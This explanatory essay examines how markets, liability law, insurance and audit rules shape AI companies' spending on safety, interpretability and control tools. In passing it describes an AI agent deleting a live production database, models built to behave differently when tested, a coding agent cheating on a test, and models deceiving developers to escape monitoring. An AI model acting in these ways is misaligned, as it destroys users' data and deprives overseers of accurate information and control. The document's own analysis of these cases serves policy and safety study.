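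The form of the fee also matters. A fee per token (a small chunk of text) raises the deployer's cost for each unit of output, so the provider can collect less of the benefit from safer training. With the same moderately similar products, a provider that charges per token would choose about 4.1 units of data instead of 6.25.

Tsoy considers several ways a government could change these choices. It could fine deployers for accidents, which raises *b*, or subsidise either kind of data. It could also audit the provider's AI model against a minimum standard, or set one for the deployers' finished products. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the original example and assumes that everyone still finds the AI model worth using.

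| Policy | Provider's data | Each deployer adds | Total effective data | Cost of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 3.5 | 6 | 40 |
| Audit requiring 25 units from the provider | 25 | 1 | 6 | 34 |
| Subsidy for half of the provider's data costs | 25 | 1 | 6 | 34, of which the government pays 12 |
| Subsidy for half of the deployers' data costs | 1.6 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 73, of which the government pays 36 |
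| Fines that double b | 6.25 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 65, plus the fines |

The audit and the provider subsidy make safety cheaper without adding any. Subsidising the deployers adds safety, but the provider almost stops its own work because its data now saves its customers less money. Fines achieve the same level of safety with less spending on data, and so would a minimum safety level of 8.5 for finished products. Tsoy warns that fines and strict minimums reduce profits, which could lead deployers to give up the AI model or the provider to leave the market. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement.

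How companies split the cost of accidents may matter less than the total. If a government shifts part of an existing accident cost from the deployers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and investment stays the same. Tsoy also expects rival providers to lower fees without changing safety, as long as switching between them is costly. Free open models are different because no provider collects fees to pay for extra training. If the ten deployers in the example all used a free model with no extra safety training, each would have to add 5 units, for a total of 50.

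### Harms outside the calculation

Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts company profits and customers' gains from their purchases, but not the harm that accidents do to consumers. On this measure, the best total in the example with moderately similar products is about 5.8 effective units, so a market that supplies 6 seems to supply slightly too much. An appendix includes that harm. If accidents harm consumers twice as much as deployers, nobody compensates the consumers, and enough data could prevent all of the harm, the best total rises to about 9.6, but the companies still supply only 6. If data can't prevent much of the harm, the best response may be to sell less of the product, and extra safety data can work against that by making the product cheaper to supply.

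Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks. It covers errors that become predictably less frequent as training data grows, such as toxic replies, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. Tsoy also assumes that each deployer's accidents grow in proportion to use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a few AI models underlie applications affecting billions of people, so one fault can spread to all of these applications at once. A company might be unable to pay for harm on that scale. The analysis also omits hidden failures, because an accident that a deployer never notices does not raise the value of *b* that the deployer acts on.

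### When safety needs a new method

More data can't always replace a new method of interpretability or control. A provider with weak incentives can still get some safety by buying a small amount of data, but a new method may need years of spending before it prevents a single accident, so weak incentives can mean that nobody develops it.

Suppose the provider in the original example could develop a monitor that halves accidents for any given amount of safety data. The monitor would save each deployer about 3.5, or 35 in total, and the provider would collect half of this through fees. The provider would therefore develop the monitor if it cost 15 but not if it cost 25, although the industry as a whole would gain in either case. The monitor would reduce accidents by only about 29%, because deployers would respond by cutting their effective safety data from 6 units to 4.2.

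This calculation assumes that only the provider can supply the monitor. If deployers could run a published version without the provider's help, the provider would have little to charge for. It also can't charge people who aren't its customers for the harm they avoid. A growing market helps cover the initial development cost, since a method is usually much cheaper to reuse than to invent and more customers can share the expense, but growth doesn't help much if the provider can't collect from those customers.

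### A weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a badly placed minimum standard can make a product less safe. It models one provider and one deployer that share the revenue from a product. Revenue rises in proportion to the product's safety, and in the simplest case each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety and earns a profit of about 0.19.

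A regulator now requires the deployer's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.50. The provider can then stop investing in safety, because the deployer has to reach 0.49 or leave the market, and the deployer can still make a very small profit by doing all the work itself. Safety falls to 0.49, and the provider's profit rises to about 0.25. By the same formulas, a lower minimum of 0.38 would do more damage, reducing safety to 0.38.

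Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to their simplified costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining. The deployers also react differently. Tsoy's deployers already make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so a weak minimum for finished products changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 regardless of what the provider has done, so a provider that cuts back loses revenue, a penalty that the minimum removes.

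A rule aimed only at companies that deploy AI models could let the models' providers leave safety work to them. This seems more likely for control tools than for interpretability, because deployers can add permissions and filters to a model they rent but can't do research that requires access to its internals.

In their analysis, Laufer and colleagues also find that rules for both companies can benefit everyone. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A voluntary agreement would be unreliable, because once the provider had invested, the deployer would earn more by adding less safety than it had promised. A company can therefore want more safety for purely commercial reasons and still need a law to get it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for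 regulation.

### How thin the evidence is

Neither paper estimates its parameters from the behaviour of real companies, but the second *International AI Safety Report* supports the general prediction that companies will invest too little. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many harms fall on third parties, so companies may not have enough incentive to fund research that reduces them. For example, people whose likeness appears in AI-generated intimate images without their consent suffer harm that the developer doesn't. Competitive pressure and uncertainty about liability law make the problem worse.

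The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that many frameworks for managing AI risk were being developed, but that significant gaps remained in validating them and putting them into practice. Uncertainty about how likely and how severe the risks are also made it hard to decide which to address first. The report treats dividing responsibility along the supply chain, and giving each company a reason to act, as a central difficulty in managing AI risk.

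Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about whether those measures work in the long run. They report that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it difficult to tell how well even the current measures reduce risk. To find out how far companies fall short, researchers would also need to know how much harm more spending would have prevented.

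## Legal liability and insurance

Damages, much like the fines in Tsoy's analysis, give a company more reason to prevent accidents by making them more expensive. They can also make a company pay for harm to people who have never bought anything from it. But damages only work if someone notices the harm and proves the case, and if the company has the money to pay.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

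Under the law of negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under one test of reasonable care, a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a cloud provider could spend $10,000 a year on a confirmation step that would remove a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The step would prevent $20,000 of expected loss a year, so leaving it out would be negligent under this test.

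Courts rarely have exact figures for judging negligence. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that in practice they mostly compare a company's behaviour with the best practices of its industry. If no developer examines its models' internals for signs of deception, a claimant will struggle to show that one developer was negligent for skipping this check. Negligence law therefore gives companies a good reason to adopt tools that their competitors already use, but a weaker reason to invent new ones.

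Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, even if it was careful. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should treat developing frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. A company that pays for every accident gains from any tool that prevents accidents for less than the accidents would cost, even if no other company uses the tool.

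Product liability covers harm from defective products. In the EU it is strict liability, so claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. In the US, claimants can allege a defective design or an inadequate warning. Many states expect claimants who allege a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which makes these cases resemble negligence cases.

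### What a claimant has to prove

Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a claimant in a negligence case must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. Refraining from building the AI system doesn't count as such a step under current US law. According to *Unsettled Law* (2024), it will be extremely difficult at trial to know whether a developer built or deployed a model negligently.

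Tools that record or explain a model's behaviour can help either side in a lawsuit. If the PocketOS deletion went to court, a full log of the agent's commands might help Anthropic argue that the loss came from Railway's missing confirmation step and an access token with too many permissions. The log would hurt Anthropic if it showed that a monitor had flagged similar behaviour a month earlier and nobody had acted. An interpretability tool might show that the model had mistaken live data for test data, or that it had recognised the live data and deleted it anyway.

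Both sides in a lawsuit can already use chat logs as evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI, alleging that its product was defective and that it failed to warn of known dangers. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies causing his death, blames use that broke its terms of service, and accuses the parents of quoting his chats selectively. The logs record what the chatbot wrote but not why it wrote it. A company that investigated why would not know in advance whether the answer would help its own case or the plaintiffs'.

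### The penalty on knowing

A company that finds a fault in its model also creates evidence that it knew about the fault, which can make it cheaper not to look. In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a fault that will cause $100 million of harm. A search would cost $1 million and would certainly find any such fault, and a repair would cost $40 million. If the developer never searches, claimants have only a 10% chance of proving negligence.

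| | Developer's expected cost under negligence | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't search | $2 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Searches, and repairs any fault | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |

Searching for the fault saves $11 million overall but, under a negligence rule, leaves the developer $7 million worse off. Finding the fault and not fixing it would be riskier still, because internal documents would make the case against the developer easier to prove. They might also expose the developer to punitive damages, which US courts can add to compensation when a defendant has been malicious or reckless.

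In this example, strict liability removes the penalty for searching because the developer pays whether or not it knew of the problem, assuming claimants can always prove the harm and its cause. Courts could also remove the penalty under negligence by treating a failure to search as careless, but only if claimants then won more than 45% of cases against developers that hadn't searched.

The penalty is largest for hidden failures, because claimants who can't find the fault themselves depend on the company's own research. Trout cites a finding that cyber insurers help clients reduce liability by hiring lawyers who bury damning information. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on internal controls. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, he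 said that an insurer could in some circumstances deny executives liability cover over a safety issue reported internally. That might push executives to fix the issue, but also to discourage reports.

### Harms larger than the company

A claimant who wins in court can't collect more than the defendant has. The economist Steven Shavell argued that parties who can't pay damages in full will disregard any liability beyond their assets, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies it to start-ups that sell AI-produced legal services.

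Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a tool that costs $100 million a year would halve that risk. The tool would cut the expected harm to society from $1 billion a year to $500 million. But the firm can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $50 million a year to $25 million, and it doesn't buy the tool.

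A richer firm would buy the tool. OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). A firm with that much to lose and the same risk would save $426 million a year by buying it.

Liability gives the firm too little incentive to reduce risk when the possible harm is much larger than its wealth. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, halving the risk would save society $5 billion a year but save the firm only $426 million. A containment system that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, without making an accident less likely, would save the firm nothing in damages, because either accident would bankrupt it. Weil similarly argues in Noema that a company has no financial reason to avoid causing harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. This weakens the financial case for buying control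 tools that mainly limit the damage after something has gone wrong.

The calculation also assumes that claimants would certainly win. If they had a one-in-five chance, the $852 billion firm would save only about $85 million a year and wouldn't buy the tool. Even if shareholders lost $852 billion in a bankruptcy, victims might recover far less, because much of an AI company's value lies in its staff and in assets that are hard to sell.

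Trout doubts that limited assets are the industry's main problem. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, but many start-ups couldn't. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders distort decisions at least as much as limited assets do. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Overconfidence could also affect the $852 billion firm, whose managers would value the tool at $426,000 a year if they believed that the risk was one in a million.

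Liability works best when victims notice a harm and can prove that a company caused it, and when the company can afford to compensate them. A deleted database or a chatbot's false statement about a refund meets these conditions much better than a rare catastrophe does.

### Punitive damages for risks nobody can insure

Weil wants courts to make AI companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm related to an uninsurable risk, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The goal, he writes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for AI companies to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

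If the same $50 billion firm caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe, $950 billion of the harm would go uncompensated. At odds of 1 in 1,000 a year, that is an expected $950 million a year. If the firm also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of a small accident with the same underlying cause, small accidents are 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, so a court would add a hundredth of the $950 billion, or $9.5 billion, to the damages for each one. A tool that halved both risks would save the firm an average of $475 million a year in punitive damages and $25 million a year in losses from the catastrophe, so the firm would now buy it for $100 million.

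The firm would also pay $100 million for a tool that halved only the small accidents, which would save almost as much money without making the catastrophe any less likely. Weil recognises this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the small accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

A court would then have to estimate how closely the two are related. Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that suitable smaller harms might be hard to find and that the damages would be a noisy signal to companies. In the example, a court that estimated the odds of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would award a tenth as much. The firm would then save about $73 million a year and go without the tool.

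There might also be no smaller accidents before a disaster. A reader of Weil's post worried that a system could cause one without warning, or take control before the courts could respond. Weil agreed that his framework wouldn't work very well if the people running AI companies expected few warnings.

His proposal would also require a large change in US law. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that hasn't happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. A law would also affect companies sooner, because courts can't announce in advance how they will decide a case. Trout warns that the change may violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil would combine these damages with strict liability and require companies to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities.

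Other scholars want liability to play a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) disputes this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI policy writer Dean Ball points to the 1980s, when uncertainty about tort law became so great that makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care providers and even local governments couldn't afford insurance or sometimes couldn't get it at all.

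### The law in late 2026

The EU is making the clearest change with its new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive covers software, including AI systems and cloud services, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

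The new rules on evidence could increase demand for tools that record what a model does. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once they have made a plausible case, courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Cutajar (2026), in *Defective By Design*, notes that if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. The law firm Matheson, in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), advises life science businesses to keep evidence about safety and design decisions easy to retrieve.

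Companies also have some reason to keep looking for faults after release. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists a product's ability to continue learning among the factors courts will consider when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared later if a missing safety update caused it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive keeps a defence for development risks, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can limit this defence only under strict conditions. An AI failure that no existing method can detect might qualify. A new interpretability method that could detect it would weaken the defence for every developer, so an industry that wanted to limit its liability would have some reason not to fund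 that research.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. PocketOS therefore couldn't use it to recover the cost of its database. The directive does cover medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter in cases about chatbots.

National governments have to write the directive into their own laws, and many were slow. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted legislation, while ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed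 in October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict product liability, and it expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

In the US, the most prominent injury cases involve chatbots and young people. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, a court rejected the company's attempt to defeat some of the claims on free-speech grounds before any trial took place. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. The terms were not immediately available.

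Tech Justice Law, a group that represents families, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

The lawsuits probably influenced products before any jury reached a verdict. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and OpenAI added protections for young users. An age limit doesn't require anyone to understand the model, so even successful lawsuits may do little for interpretability. Ball also points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement and set no precedent. Other developers then learn that such harm can be expensive, but not what a court would consider reasonable care.

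Two Senate bills from 2025 would have opposite effects on AI companies' liability. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let people bring product liability claims against AI companies under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published technical information about their models.

### What boiler insurers did

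An insurer that has to pay for accidents can also try to prevent them. It can inspect a client's systems, charge less if the client uses a monitor, or refuse to cover an agent with access to live data. A deployer might then buy a control tool because its insurer requires it, even if the deployer has never had an accident.

The usual precedent is the steam boiler. In the 1850s boilers exploded almost once every four days, according to Munich Re, which now owns the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. Many people called the explosions acts of God, and factory owners assumed they would lose a worker or two. In 1857 some young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a science club that often discussed boilers. Several members later helped found Hartford Steam Boiler, which opened in 1866 and combined insurance with inspection. An 1869 report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and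 Insurance* describes a company of this kind with 2,500 boilers in its care. When one in Providence suffered slight damage, an inspector examined the ruptured sheet at once and the company paid for repairs.

Boilers were well suited to insurance backed by inspection. They exploded often enough for an insurer to estimate the cost, and an inspector could find many weaknesses by looking. Profit wasn't the only motive for inspecting them, since England's pioneering inspection association grew out of a public meeting after a disastrous explosion in 1854. An AI insurer could inspect permissions and backups in much the same way, but it would need much better interpretability methods to inspect a model for hidden failures.

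### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make a client careless, since someone else will pay for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh this carelessness. He finds they are most likely to do so for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because companies already have commercial reasons to prevent small product failures. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against routine pollution sometimes led companies to do more harm, while insurance against large spills and leaks seems to have made them safer.

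Insurers also do more to reduce risk when they have a few large clients and specialise in one industry. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. An insurer with little competition has more reason to pay for safety research, because rivals can't easily take the clients whose risks it has reduced. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their clients, have an especially good record.

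Insurers' incentive to prevent accidents also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce its payouts by helping a client win in court instead of preventing the accident. An insurer with a monopoly might even oppose a new safety tool, because once one developer adopted it, the insurer's other clients would look careless without it. Trout therefore favours clear, strict liability.

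Trout doesn't expect the market to create these conditions for AI. He proposes a law that would require a few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophic risks and stop them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that they won't supply much more than $500 million of such cover, so governments would have to push developers to form a mutual insurer or force insurers to share the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though it didn't fund the article.

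Even $20 billion of insurance wouldn't change the $50 billion firm's decision. If it paid out after the firm had lost everything, the tool would reduce the insurer's expected loss by $10 million a year and the firm's by $25 million. Together they would save $35 million, still well short of the tool's $100 million price.

### Exclusions and AI policies

Many ordinary insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover accidents it causes. Insurers have begun to exclude these accidents. In January 2026 the body that writes standard US policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. An exclusion makes a deployer bear more of its own losses, which gives it a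 reason to buy control tools. But it also removes an insurer that might have required those tools, and leaves less money for victims if the deployer can't pay.

Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that they cover security failures caused by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover may have only $500,000 for an AI claim. It adds that cyber policies are usually written for losses caused by an intruder. The PocketOS agent used valid credentials, so a cyber policy might not cover that kind of loss at all.

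Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million, while specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." One reason is that many claims could arrive at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

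Insurers often set the terms of these policies by running simulations to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an informal audit. This gives developers a commercial reason to reduce the errors that appear in simulations, but much less reason to look for faults that appear only when nobody is testing the system.

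## Laws that require explanations and audits

Liability makes a company pay only after its product has hurt someone. A law that requires a company to explain its decisions or open its records to an auditor can create demand for tools earlier. US lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, so consumer credit shows what kind of tool such laws produce.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her its specific reasons or tell her how to get them. Telling her that her score was too low isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes official comments on Regulation B, which implements the act. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if she can't see how it relates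 to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address for long enough.

Lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons they give for a refusal. The comments describe two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 20 for payment history. If applicants who only just passed average 45 and 25, her bigger shortfall is in income, 15 points against 5. If all applicants average 50 and 45, her bigger shortfall is in payment history, 25 points against 20. The main reason given for the same refusal can therefore depend on which method the lender uses.

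Both methods suit a scorecard that adds up points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of income may depend on a dozen other factors, so there may be no separate points to compare.

### The federal guidance that still stands

In a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the CFPB said lenders could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give accurate reasons for adverse decisions. Not understanding their own model was no defence. It added in a note that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model. Lenders had to be able to check how accurate the approximation was, which might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. This gave lenders a reason to pay for explanations that were accurate as well as plausible.

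The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). On the same day it withdrew a second circular, published in the Federal Register (2024), on whether lenders that use AI could rely on a sample checklist of reasons.

The act and Regulation B still apply, so lenders must give applicants accurate reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which affects the statement of reasons. One removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending rule could be illegal if it disadvantaged one group. The regulation now gives lenders less reason to buy software that searches their models for such effects.

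Banks also have guidance on validating their models, meaning checking that a model is sound and performs as intended. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main federal guidance in 2011. They and a third regulator replaced it in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends testing a model, examining whether its concept is sound, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it in use. However, the guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-moving, so it covers a bank's loan-scoring model but not an agent that answers customers. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

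### How LIME and SHAP work

Researchers at the University of Washington developed LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known tools for explaining a machine-learning model's decisions. Neither tool began as a response to lending law.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain one applicant's score, LIME creates many altered copies of her application, such as one with a slightly higher income or one fewer missed payment. It runs the copies through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in the sum show which features mattered most for applicants like her. LIME needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal computations.

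Explaining a model's predictions can be enough to expose a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor image classifier that used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. They showed 27 machine-learning students some of its predictions, and 10 of them trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953. It considers every order in which the members could join and gives each member the average of what they added on joining. SHAP treats the features of an application as the team and the score as the winnings.

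Suppose a credit model gives an applicant 700 points. Her score would be 600 if the model counted neither her income nor her payment history, 640 with income alone, and 620 with payment history alone. In practice, leaving out a feature usually means replacing it with values from other applicants.

| Order | Income adds | Payment history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 | 60 |
| Payment history first | 80 | 20 |
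| Average (Shapley value) | 60 | 40 |

Income accounts for 60 points of the rise from 600 to 700, and payment history for the other 40. To explain a refusal, a lender would look for the features that lowered the score most. A model with 20 features has over a million combinations to test, so SHAP usually estimates the averages from a sample, although faster exact methods exist for some types of model.

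### Whether the explanations are faithful

In the example, income alone adds 40 points and payment history alone adds 20. The other 40 points appear only when the model has both. Shapley's method gives each feature half of them, which is a reasonable convention, but another method could divide them differently. For example, measuring each feature by how far the score falls without it would give income 80 points and payment history 60, for a total of 140, even though the score rose by only 100.

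With more features, explanation methods can also disagree about which feature matters most. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data that included German loan records, and found that the methods often disagreed about the top features. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements at work, and practitioners often settled them with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

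A company can also build a model that causes these tools to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial applicants, many of whom don't resemble real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that could distinguish the artificial applicants from real ones. One classified real loan applicants by gender but used a harmless feature for the artificial ones. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless feature, while SHAP was harder to fool. Even if no lender does this, the result matters for AI safety, where the worry is a model that behaves well only during tests.

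Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that companies shouldn't rely on such explanations. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong. Rudin would use models simple enough for people to read, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. She doubts that such models are usually less accurate when the data consists of meaningful features like income and age. In 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain black-box models of home-equity loans, Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate.

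Rudin also gives a commercial reason why black boxes persist. A company can charge for a proprietary model that nobody else can inspect, but it will struggle to charge for a rule that fits on an index card. If she is right, the market can favour opaque models even when a readable one would work just as well. Her solution is much harder to apply to a large language model, because no one knows how to write a short list of rules that does the same work.

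### Why an approximate reason can still help

According to the CFPB's withdrawn circular, the notices are meant to prevent discrimination and educate consumers. An applicant who learns that her payment history counted against her can check her credit file for a mistake. She can do this without knowing whether it lowered her score by 40 points or 55. To educate consumers, an explanation only has to name the right factors, and an approximate method will often do that.

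The defence fails when the explanation gives the wrong factor. An applicant might spend a year paying off debts that had little to do with why the lender refused her. The defence also gives little support to using such explanations for more general-purpose AI. A loan application contains a few features that people understand, so a list of the important ones is informative. But if a coding agent cheated on a test, a list of the words in its instructions that most affected its output wouldn't show whether it knew it was cheating.

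Lending law gave lenders a reason to buy explanation tools and software vendors a reason to sell them. Seven companies supplied products when the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford evaluated tools for explaining credit models. The law requires a lender to name the factors it scored, and LIME and SHAP produce a ranked list of factors. Since lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted, the law gives them no reason to pay for research into a model's internal computations. The law also requires the stated factors to be accurate, but applicants can't test this, and the guidance that told lenders to validate their approximations is no longer in effect.

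This case is also weak evidence of what commercial incentives do by themselves. Congress created the demand, academics invented the two tools, and companies then adapted and sold them. The case therefore supports premise 1 only when a law adds to commercial incentives, and premise 5 only for the later part of the work.

### What the audit rules of 2026 cover

Newer laws cover the most powerful general-purpose models and mostly rely on audits instead of explanations. None requires an auditor to examine a model's internal computations, although the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request the access it might need to do so.

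| Rule | What it covers | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers |
| California SB 813 | Internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with state law | No |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and standards for AI auditors | Doesn't set out what to look for inside a model |
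| EU AI Act | Compliance by general-purpose models, and systemic risks | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate a model |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No |

Illinois, which has the strictest rule of the American states, requires independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

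Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill is now called, each developer writes and publishes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow that framework. If a developer promises to examine each new model for internal signs of deception, the auditor can check whether it did. A developer might therefore prefer to promise less, such as only testing the model's behaviour, and the auditor would then check that instead.

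The act makes it hard for developers to ignore hidden failures entirely. Their frameworks must cover the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company, and the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They must do so within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. But a developer that never detects the deception has nothing to report, so better detection tools bring extra legal duties, much as they can create evidence of negligence.

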